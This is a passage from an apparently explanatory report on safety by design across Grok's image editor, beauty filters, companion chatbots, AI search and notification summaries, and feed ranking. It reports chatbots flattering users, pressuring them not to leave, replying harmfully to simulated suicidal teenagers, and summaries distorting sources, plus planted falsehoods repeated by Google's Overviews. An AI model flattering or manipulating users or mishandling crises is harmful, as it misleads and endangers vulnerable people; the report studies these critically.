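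Moderation did not keep up. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible, according to Holyrood.

### What could X have done before launch?

Oregon alleges that Grok lacked safeguards that were standard in the industry, including adequate red-teaming before release, filters on prompts and outputs, independent evaluations, and monitoring of how users got past restrictions. A court may take years to decide whether that is true, but X's later conduct is good evidence of what was feasible. About three weeks after the image editor appeared, X announced a rule against editing real people into revealing clothing, and nothing suggests that the rule needed a technical breakthrough.

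The misuse was also foreseeable. By 2023, eSafety had received reports of students making sexual images of classmates, and Thorn warned in 2024 that children were using such tools to bully each other. "Bikini", "remove" and "clothing" were among the prominent words in the requests that Bouchaud collected. A user doesn't have to circumvent anything to type "put her in a bikini", and a tester would probably have tried such a request early on. The company's point about determined abusers is fair for some users, and no filter will stop all of them.

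X could also have asked users' permission before Grok edited their photos, since it knew which account had posted each one. A group of state attorneys general later called on X to let users control whether Grok could edit their content, according to the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia (*Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*). X eventually added a setting that blocks Grok's edits, but users must turn it on separately for each picture, according to the website AI Productivity. This contradicts eSafety's principle that protective settings should be on from the start.

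Requiring permission by default would probably have done more good than the clothing rule, because clothing is a poor proxy for consent. One request in Bouchaud's report was to put a teenage girl in an SS uniform, which no rule about bikinis would catch. Requiring permission would also block harmless jokes and satire about politicians, but X could have made an exception for non-sexual pictures of public figures. Public figures appeared in only 6% of the images Bouchaud examined, so most of the people who needed protection were not famous.

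Two other measures needed no new technology. X could have shown each result privately to the person who asked for it, instead of having Grok's account publish it under the original photo. It could also have released the image features to a small share of users first. According to Virginia's complaint, they went to all users in December. A trial with a few thousand people would have shown what they were asking for while there were still few victims.

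### Filters that change the user's own face

A beauty filter raises none of these consent problems when people use it on themselves, and it produces no prohibited images for a classifier to detect. The filter may be working exactly as its maker intended. The main choices are whether to offer it, to whom, and with what default settings.

Experiments give some reason for caution, though less than public debate might suggest. Mills, Musto and colleagues (2018), in *"Selfie" Harm*, randomly assigned 110 female undergraduates to post an untouched selfie, to post one they could retake and retouch, or to do neither. Both groups that posted selfies felt more anxious and less attractive afterwards than the control group. Retouching didn't prevent these effects, but they also occurred without it. The study measured feelings immediately afterwards in a small group of adults, so it can't establish how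 years of daily filtering affect a thirteen-year-old.

In November 2024, without waiting for firmer evidence, TikTok said it would stop under-18s from using some effects that alter appearance, but would still allow obviously comic ones, such as animal ears. This distinction is sensible because a subtle filter can pass for the user's own face on a good day, and users are less likely to compare their real faces unfavourably with a comic effect. The limit works only if TikTok knows which users are under 18.

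Meta considered a broader ban on effects that imitate cosmetic surgery, but Mark Zuckerberg vetoed it in 2020, according to a lawsuit that Massachusetts brought in 2023. The state quoted internal messages in which he wrote that there was "clear demand" for the effects and that he had seen "no data" showing harm. Meta answered that it bans filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery, changes in skin colour or extreme weight loss, and that it tells viewers when someone has used a filter.

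Zuckerberg was right to ask for data, but a lack of data is a weak reason to release an effect to children when Meta is better placed than anyone to collect it. Meta could have limited the effects to adults while it ran a proper trial. Its label only warns viewers and does nothing for the user, who already knows she has a filter on.

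## What should a chatbot inside a social or messaging app be built to do?

A chatbot in a messaging app appears in the same list as a user's friends but, unlike them, always answers immediately. It can also be hard to remove. In 2023, Snapchat pinned its chatbot, My AI, to the top of users' chat lists and at first let only paying subscribers remove it.

People who download a companion app have decided to try a companion, but someone who opens a messaging app to text their sister may end up confiding in its chatbot without having made that choice, because it was there. Calling the chatbot an assistant doesn't prevent this. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found that a third of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly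 through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Trying an AI for emotional support also makes people more likely to choose one again. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute text chat, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human. They found the AI more supportive than they had expected, which may be a good reason to choose it again. But the alternative was a stranger, so the experiments don't show that people would prefer a chatbot to a friend.

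A cautious platform would keep the chatbot out of the chat list until a user adds it, and let anyone remove it permanently, though fewer people would then discover a tool they might like. Once someone adds it, the chatbot should do what the platform offers it for, make clear that it is software, and let people leave when they want to. It also has to handle the few conversations in which someone is in danger.

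### What trials of chatbot use have found

Many users say that chatbots help them. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after the chats than before them. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found that older people who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had little human contact. But among those users, people who depended on it emotionally were lonelier. Longer randomised trials are more informative, because an improvement measured straight after a chat may fade and a survey taken once can't separate cause from effect.

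Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started on these measures. This doesn't establish that chatbots make people lonely, because participants decided how long to chat, and somebody having a lonely month may well chat for longer.

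The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are better evidence, and they found tiny effects. People assigned personal topics finished 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than people who chose their own topics, and were slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than using none.

The trial in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi et al., 2026) found a clearer change in what people preferred. Daily chats shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. Among people assigned to personal conversations, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%.

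*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared chatbot use with another activity, which Fang's trial did not. For three weeks, 183 people either chatted daily with the companion app Replika or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming. A trial of that size could easily miss a small effect, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that companion chatbots are habit-forming for nearly everyone who tries them.

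To test the effects of a chatbot's personality, Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Each of 2,028 adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People with the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people with the colder versions.

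For the average adult, a month of light use seems to do little measurable harm or lasting good, although it can change whom people want to talk to. These trials are much less informative about children or people in crisis, and they are too small to detect rare disasters. If a chatbot contributed to one death per 100,000 users, a trial of 2,000 people would almost certainly record none, while an app with a hundred million users would have a thousand. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, likewise treats harms such as dependence as documented in some groups but not yet measured across the population.

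The worst cases are known mainly from lawsuits such as Megan Garcia's against Character.AI, which the companies settled before any court decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death. Allegations like hers are a good reason to test how chatbots respond to suicidal teenagers, but they can't establish how often chatbots respond badly.

### Personality, memory and flattery

A chatbot that writes "I care" or "I missed you" invites the user to treat it as a friend with feelings, and perhaps to feel guilty about neglecting it. Young people tend to like this style. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15, two short conversations between a chatbot and a pupil whose classmates had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot promised to be there for her. In the other, it was kind but pointed out that AI has no feelings. Two-thirds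 of the children preferred the first style and 14% the second, compared with 53% and 29% of parents.

The children felt closer to the warmer chatbot but did not find it significantly more helpful. Those who preferred it tended to have weaker family relationships and more anxiety. They may be the most likely to become dependent on a chatbot, but they may also most need a kind reply. The study can't show which matters more, because the children only read the conversations and didn't take part in them.

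The safer setting is a friendly chatbot that never claims to have feelings or a life of its own. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, users gave up less over time by having a colder chatbot. The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, and users never rated them as more helpful. The chatbot does not need to be cold, though. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version at the end of the trial, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

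Privacy is a better reason than attachment to limit a chatbot's memory. In the same trial, giving the model access to earlier chats had little effect on attachment and none on wellbeing, but people told even the coldest chatbots a good deal about themselves. A platform could let users see and delete what the chatbot has stored, and switch memory off by default for children. Without memory, however, users have to repeat themselves, and the chatbot may miss the significance of "I'm feeling like that again" from someone who mentioned self-harm last week.

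Flattery does harm by making people surer of themselves when they are wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, yet the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a franker one. The flattered group felt 25% more in the right and was 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

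Participants also rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher and were keener to use it again. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings will therefore tend to make it more flattering. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because it had become too flattering in this way. The flattering replies in the experiments seldom mentioned the other person in the conflict, which suggests that a simple remedy is for the chatbot to ask how the argument looked from the other side. Platforms have to accept that some users will like the chatbot less if it does this.

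### Goodbyes and notifications

Companion apps earn money from advertising and subscriptions, so they have an incentive to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in popular companion apps, chat briefly and then say goodbye. The chatbots answered 37% of the 1,200 goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as "You're leaving already?" or a hint that they had something to show the user first.

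In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies to a goodbye increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or angry, with enjoyment playing little part, so long sessions are poor evidence that people value a chatbot. Users lose nothing when a chatbot accepts their first goodbye. The company may not lose much in the long run either, since people who noticed the manipulation were more inclined to leave the app.

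Notifications could apply the same pressure to someone who isn't using the chatbot. On a locked phone, "I've been thinking about you" looks much like a message from a person. The evidence on this is limited. Every participant in Fang's trial got daily reminders, so the trial can't show what effect the reminders had. Still, a platform loses little by having the chatbot write first only when a user has asked it to, for example to practise Spanish every evening.

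Limits on session length are harder to get right. California requires companion chatbots, by default, to remind children to take breaks, and a reminder is only a small nuisance. A hard cut-off after an hour is riskier, because it could end a conversation just as a teenager starts to explain that she isn't safe at home.

### Romance, age and Meta's written rules

Romantic role-play can deepen an adult's dependence on a chatbot, but many adults choose it knowingly and some value it highly. De Freitas and colleagues note that users described something like grief when Replika removed erotic role-play. With a child, the chatbot is simulating a sexual or romantic relationship with someone too young for one, so the safer setting is to refuse altogether. To apply different rules to adults and children, the platform has to know or estimate who is a child. If it treats everyone as a child when in doubt,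 some adults will have to prove their age or accept a more restricted chatbot.

Meta's own rules were once much looser. In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training chatbots for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They listed a reply admiring the body of a shirtless eight-year-old as acceptable, but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

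The document was over 200 pages long, and according to its own text, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it. It also included a note that the standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" replies.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He also admitted that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. The company declined to share the revised document. Senator Hawley demanded that Meta preserve its records (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025), and Senator Markey urged it to keep minors away from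 its chatbots altogether.

The standards are evidence of what Meta permitted, but not of how often its chatbots behaved that way. They also show that a long written standard with senior approval, like Meta's, can still allow behaviour it shouldn't. An outside reader would probably have spotted the problem in minutes, which is a good argument for letting outsiders read such documents before launch.

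### When a user is in danger

Researchers can't ethically expose suicidal teenagers to an untested chatbot, so they use one model to play the teenager and another to judge the replies. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 simulated conversations with publicly available products. The six simulated users, two of them teenagers, were either thinking about suicide or planning it. The judging model counted harmful behaviour in each conversation, such as agreeing that things were hopeless, steering the user away from professional care or helping with a plan.

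Replika behaved harmfully at least five times in 76.7% of its conversations, and Character.AI did so in 85.0% to 92.5%, depending on the character. Among general-purpose chatbots, the rate was 82.5% for xAI's Grok 4.3, 35.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The judge was an OpenAI model, though it scored Anthropic's product best. It may also have been strict, since it found at least one fault in nearly half of Claude's conversations. The gap between the best and worst products is still too large for the judge alone to explain.

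*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to tell a chatbot that it is talking to a teenager. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which covered 18 models and 32,555 simulated conversations with users aged 13 to 17. In half of the conversations, a system prompt stated the user's age group and told the model to put safety first, avoid romance and emotional dependence, and encourage the user to seek help from trusted people. The failure rate was 43.3% without this prompt and 24.9% with it. The scoring was strict, because failing a criterion in any version of a scenario counted as failing it for the whole scenario.

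The prompt worked much better for some problems than for others. Failures on romantic or sexual boundaries fell from 26% to 5%, and failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, although many of the improved replies only partly met the criterion. The failure rate stayed at 52% when a teenager hinted at suicide. Adding a sentence to a system prompt seems to work better for stopping a chatbot from doing something than for teaching it to notice what a teenager implies.

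Chatbots need to do more than recognise a crisis. Grok recognised it in 85.0% of the conversations run by Liao and colleagues and still did badly. Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that some models write before they answer. When that reasoning included the risk but left out some of the steps the situation called for, 58% of replies failed, close to the 66% that failed when models missed the risk. When the reasoning included every step, 14% failed. Models that deliberately skipped a step nearly always did so because the teenager had refused help. Designers therefore need to specify what the chatbot does after a refusal. It could respect a teenager's wish not to call a hotline, but still ask whether she is safe tonight and which adult she would trust.

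A cautious chatbot also has drawbacks. It will sometimes offer a crisis line to a student who says, as a figure of speech, that homework is killing him. Users who get a hotline number every time they say something sad may stop telling the chatbot when they are sad.

### What platforms now offer teenagers

Meta has added several protections since the Reuters report. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. In July it announced that it would alert parents if a teenager's AI chats suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents*, 2026). The alerts also cover conversations about self-harm (Hutchinson, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*, 2026). In October Meta introduced controls in its Meta AI app that show parents the topics their children have asked about but not the conversations (Hutchinson,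 *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). The controls are available worldwide and cover the past seven days (CoRRiENTE, *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に*, 2026).

Other companies have made different choices. OpenAI gave ChatGPT parental controls in September 2025, which let parents set quiet hours, turn off memory and receive alerts about acute distress. It later began to estimate from users' behaviour whether they are under 18. Snapchat lets parents stop My AI from replying to their child. Character.AI went furthest and ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. That removes the hazard for every child the company identifies, but it also takes the chats away from teenagers who used them harmlessly to write stories.

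Parental controls help only children whose parents set them up, and alerts work only if the software detects the danger. These controls can also backfire. Showing parents only the topics of a child's conversations is a reasonable compromise, but even a list of topics could expose a gay teenager to hostile parents. A girl who knows the app may alert her father won't use it to disclose that he hits her. Companies could let teenagers name another trusted adult to receive the alerts.

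Independent evidence on these safeguards is much weaker than the evidence on chatbots' replies. Mock and colleagues tested models without the protections an app adds. Neither they nor Liao and colleagues tested parental controls or age prediction. For age prediction, the most useful figures would be how many thirteen-year-olds the software treats as adults and how many adults it treats as children. A company could measure both with volunteers of known age before using the software to decide which chatbot a child gets.

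## How accurate must an AI summary be?

People read an AI summary instead of the original, so most won't notice when the two differ. The acceptable number of errors depends on the stakes, so each subject needs its own limit.

### Where the errors come from

Google makes its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many search results, in two steps. The search engine retrieves pages that seem relevant, and a version of Google's Gemini model then condenses them into a short answer with links (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*). Apple's notification summaries need only the condensing step, because the messages are already on the phone.

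Some errors begin with a bad source. The FBI says an Oregon man posed as an NFL player with the help of planted falsehoods that Google's AI Overviews repeated. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women, according to *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

A summary of a good source can also be misleading. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an Overview described NASA's crewed Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, although according to the cited page it would only loop around it. Other summaries leave out a qualification. If a page gives a dose for adults with healthy kidneys and the summary doesn't mention kidneys, the advice may be dangerous even if every word is accurate. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got their facts right but failed on context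 in this way.

A summary can also join true statements that don't belong together. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this "entity conflation", as when facts about two people appear in an answer about one of them. Apple's feature made this error more likely because it condensed several notifications from the same app into one sentence, as MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) explains.

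Some statements have no source. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The Overview's advice was to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. The model may sometimes write an answer from its training and find citations afterwards, though the researchers couldn't confirm this.

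### Why few readers check

An Overview appears above the pages that could correct it. In a randomised field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite, Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and did not make users more satisfied. Some users who don't click have no need to check the Overview, such as those who only want a film's release date. Chatbot users don't click much either. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they follow the links.

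People check summaries even less on a lock screen, where they glance at a notification for a second or two, often while doing something else. The logo beside the notification also suggests that a news organisation wrote the words.

### Apple's false headlines

In December 2024 the BBC complained to Apple about a notification summary that carried the BBC's logo and read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the suspect in the killing of an American health insurance executive, had not shot himself. Willison (2024) noted that the same feature had turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested". He understood that a small model on the phone wrote the summaries.

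Apple first promised an update to make clearer which text was a summary, according to iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment*. The update would have helped readers recognize a summary but not see that it was false. In January 2025 Apple instead withdrew the summaries for news and entertainment apps, according to its statement to Silicon Republic (2025), but kept them for other apps.

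Apple's notification summaries for news apps came back that July in a test version of iOS 26, and in the public release that autumn. Users now choose whether to turn them on for news, and those who do see a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." They can also report a bad summary, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. 9to5Mac later observed that Apple has said little about whether it made the summaries more accurate.

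Asking people first is an improvement, because nobody now gets rewritten headlines without choosing them. The warning helps much less, because a reader can verify a summary only by opening the story, and then the summary has saved no time. Apple could also have avoided most of the risk by not rewriting single headlines, since a headline is already a summary that a journalist has checked.

### Google's Overviews, from glue to liver tests

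Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. Within days, users were sharing answers that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a small rock every day. Google traced the rock advice to a satirical article and the glue advice to a forum post. It said such answers were rare, but that it had limited its use of satire and forum posts and restricted the searches that trigger an Overview.

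These answers did little harm because they were absurd. In January 2026, the Guardian reported health errors that were much easier to believe. According to its *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026), Google had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, and experts called this advice "really dangerous". Many of these patients struggle to keep their weight up. Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026) adds that a cancer charity got different answers when it repeated the same search. A tester who tries a question only once can therefore miss a dangerous answer that another user sees.

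Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", and that Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts from web pages that it has long shown above its results. However, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care, and found that the two were inconsistent with each other in 33% of the cases where both appeared on the same page.

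Gregory (2026) reports in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* that Google nevertheless removed some health summaries within days, after the Guardian found false information about liver function tests. This information could have led people with serious liver disease to think they were well. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory also criticised Google for giving little prominence to warnings that its medical answers might be wrong.

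### Measured error rates

The largest study of AI answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In the study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists scored 2,709 answers from May and June 2025 for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own slant. The journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer, according to DW (2025), one of the broadcasters.

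They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, while the other three assistants had one in 30% to 37%. Results also varied widely by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers on the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

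The 20% figure for accuracy is a better guide to how often readers were misinformed than the 45% figure, because the latter includes answers that were true but badly sourced. The questions also included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would make. The broadcasters had an interest in the result, since they compete with these assistants for readers.

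The answers were already improving. The BBC had run an earlier round by itself, and the share of answers to its own questions that had a significant problem fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the later one. The EBU wanted to repeat the research regularly, but according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures, which come from models that are now well out of date.

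At the New York Times's request, the start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown in search results, on a standard set of difficult factual questions. The Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model, according to Search Engine Land. But Webb (2026) reports in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that only 39% of the February Overviews were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some of the official answers were wrong. Webb replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of the same result on Google's own corrected version of the questions.

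Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 real searches from Google's lists of trending topics in March and April 2026. They broke the resulting Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them and contradicted 2.7%. Some of the unsupported claims may have come from social media posts that the researchers couldn't collect, and the most generous allowance for this lowers the 11% to about 5%. Health Overviews were the most faithful to their sources, with about 95% of claims supported, but the sample included only 74 of them.

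Agnoli and colleagues got a much worse result in September 2026, when they put 3,611 detailed medical questions to Google. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 57% of the statements that carried a citation. Part of the gap probably comes from the questions, which were longer and harder than most searches, and part from the different software used to check the citations.

Support is also a poor measure of whether an answer is right. In the same study, Overviews with well-supported statements scored no better against doctors' marking schemes than the rest. For 2,065 of the questions, doctors had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the Overviews for those questions contained one. That rate is high for mistakes that experts had predicted, but it doesn't apply to all health searches, because doctors name such errors where they expect them. Overviews did better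 in emergencies, recommending care with the right urgency in 95% of 413 cases, though in the other 21 or so, people might have waited too long.

### How many errors are too many?

Google handles more than five trillion searches a year. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, estimates that about 225 billion summaries a year are false or misleading. That figure requires Overviews to appear on about half of all searches. Xu and colleagues found them on 13.7% of searches, which would reduce the total to about 62 billion a year, or 170 million a day. Both totals also assume that everyday searches are as hard as Oumi's questions, so the true number is probably lower.

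A total like this says little about harm, because it counts a wrong release date and a wrong dose as one error each. Suppose a search engine shows a million summaries a day about film plots and a million about drug doses, and one in a thousand is wrong. Each subject then produces 1,000 errors a day. The film errors might start some arguments. For the doses, assume that one reader in ten acts on the wrong figure without checking it, and that this injures one in twenty of those who do:

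1,000,000 summaries × 1/1,000 wrong × 1/10 acted on × 1/20 injured = 5 injuries a day

That is about 1,800 injuries a year. To reduce it to one a year, the search engine would need an error rate of about one in 1.8 million, far too low for any practical test before launch to confirm. Film summaries could be wrong ten times as often, at one in a hundred, and still injure nobody. The calculation shows which numbers a platform needs. The one in ten and the one in twenty used here are guesses, but a platform could estimate both from user research and medical advice.

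News about named people needs a different calculation, because a false summary can harm them even if readers never act on it. If a summary falsely calls someone a criminal, that person suffers as soon as other people believe it.

The strongest argument for tolerating some errors is that people also find wrong answers without AI. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that Oumi's test did not examine whether ordinary search results would have served users better. If the web pages people would otherwise read gave a wrong dose one time in 500, a summary that was wrong one time in 1,000 could halve the injuries. But someone who reads three pages may notice that they disagree, and someone who reads a single confident answer does not have that chance. A search company that relies on this argument should have to measure how often people accept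 wrong answers with the summaries and without them.

### Designing for the errors that remain

For doses, the safest design is to have no summary. The search engine can show the dosing table from an official leaflet word for word, so that no model can leave out the information about kidneys. Agnoli and colleagues want Google to switch Overviews off, or refer people to a doctor, when a health question is complex or risky. In an emergency, showing nothing would be worse than showing an answer that usually sends people to hospital, but a fixed message approved by doctors could send them there more reliably.

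Google already limits AI summaries on some subjects. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Overviews appeared on 7.5% of trending political searches but 26.6% of trending health searches. Google doesn't publish its criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether it has weighed the risks or is avoiding controversy. Removing summaries for individual searches after a newspaper has found them is a weaker safeguard than withholding them by subject, because the next patient may word the question differently.

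Visible sources help the minority of readers who check them but can make matters worse for everyone else. Agnoli and colleagues cite research finding that people trust AI answers more when they carry citations. A platform should therefore do the checking itself before it shows the summary. The software that Xu and colleagues used to compare claims with sources agreed with human reviewers on 98 of 100 test cases. A search engine could run a similar check and delete any sentence that its source doesn't support. This would catch the misread Moon mission but not the fake football player, because that summary matched its sources.

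AI features should also decline to answer more often. Across all 3,113 questions in the EBU and BBC study, assistants refused to answer only 17, although many of their answers were poor. Conflicting sources are a good reason to decline, or at least to report the conflict. For an earthquake's death toll, an accurate answer may be a range with the time of the latest count. Users will find some of these answers unhelpful, and a company that judges its summaries by how many people read them will be tempted to publish guesses instead.

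Publishers need a quick way to correct summaries of their work, because readers blame them too. In a survey described in Press Gazette's *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, 35% of British adults agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. The BBC got Apple to act after about a month of public complaint, but a local paper could not expect the same result. A better system would give publishers a named contact and a deadline, and withdraw the disputed summary while somebody checked it. Publishers should also be able to keep their pages out of summaries. When Xu and colleagues ran their study, the available controls for this also affected how a page appeared in ordinary search.

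People and companies named in a false summary need the same route, and in Germany they now have some legal leverage. In June 2026 a court there held Google liable for false AI Overview answers, according to *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026). Forrester reports that by October two German courts had treated AI answers as the platform's own speech. This makes it harder for a search engine to blame the pages it drew on.

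## What does safety by design ask of recommender systems?

A recommender system can do harm even when everything it shows is true and permitted. One video about eating very little is unlikely to hurt a fifteen-year-old, but three hundred of them in a week might. A moderator reviewing those videos one at a time could approve them all, so a platform has to look for this kind of harm in the ranking.

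### How ranking works

X has published code for its "For You" feed. The description by X (2026) follows a pattern that most large platforms share. When someone opens the app, the software gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the person follows, and posts by strangers that resemble what the person has engaged with before. It drops duplicates, posts the person has already seen and anything from an account they have blocked. A model then uses the person's history to predict how likely they are to take each of 15 actions on each post, such as liking it, replying, pausing on it or blocking its author. The software combines these predictions into a score:

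Score = sum of (weight of each action × predicted probability of that action)

Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. What the person does next becomes part of the history used for the next round of predictions.

The company chooses the weights, and a small change to them can alter what people see. Suppose a video app ranks two clips for a teenager called Maya, one showing a recipe and the other promoting extreme dieting. A like is worth 10 points and a tap on "not interested" is worth −20. The table uses invented probabilities and two possible weights for watching to the end.

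| Clip | Chance of a like | Chance of watching to the end | Chance of "not interested" | Score if watching is worth 5 | Score if watching is worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 20% | 30% | 1% | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Extreme diet | 5% | 70% | 5% | 3.0 | 5.1 |

With a weight of 5, the diet clip scores 10 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.70 − 20 × 0.05 = 3.0, and the recipe ranks first. Raising the weight to 8 puts the diet clip first, although Maya is four times as likely to like the recipe and five times as likely to reject the diet clip.

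Viewing time has this effect because people watch things they wouldn't choose. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Arvind Narayanan warned that ranking by such passive signals amplifies "trashy content" that people can't help staring at.

### How a feed narrows

After Maya watches the diet clip, the added viewing data raises the model's estimate of the chance that she will finish the next one like it, so that clip moves up her feed. She watches some of these clips simply because they are there. Recipes move down, so she has fewer chances to like one. After a few weeks she may see little except dieting, though neither she nor anyone at the company chose this.

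*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested a political version of this loop in a controlled experiment. Personalised rankings that rewarded engagement made audiences more polarised and increased their consumption of extreme material.

But a narrow feed can also reflect what somebody wants, as when a keen cyclist's feed is full of bicycles. Studies have found that viewers of extreme YouTube channels often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Many people had earlier suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading viewers to those channels.

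In February 2023, Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users to rate the first ten tweets that the site's engagement ranking had picked for them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had chosen, so at least for politics, engagement was a poor guide to what they said they wanted.

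### Experiments that changed real feeds

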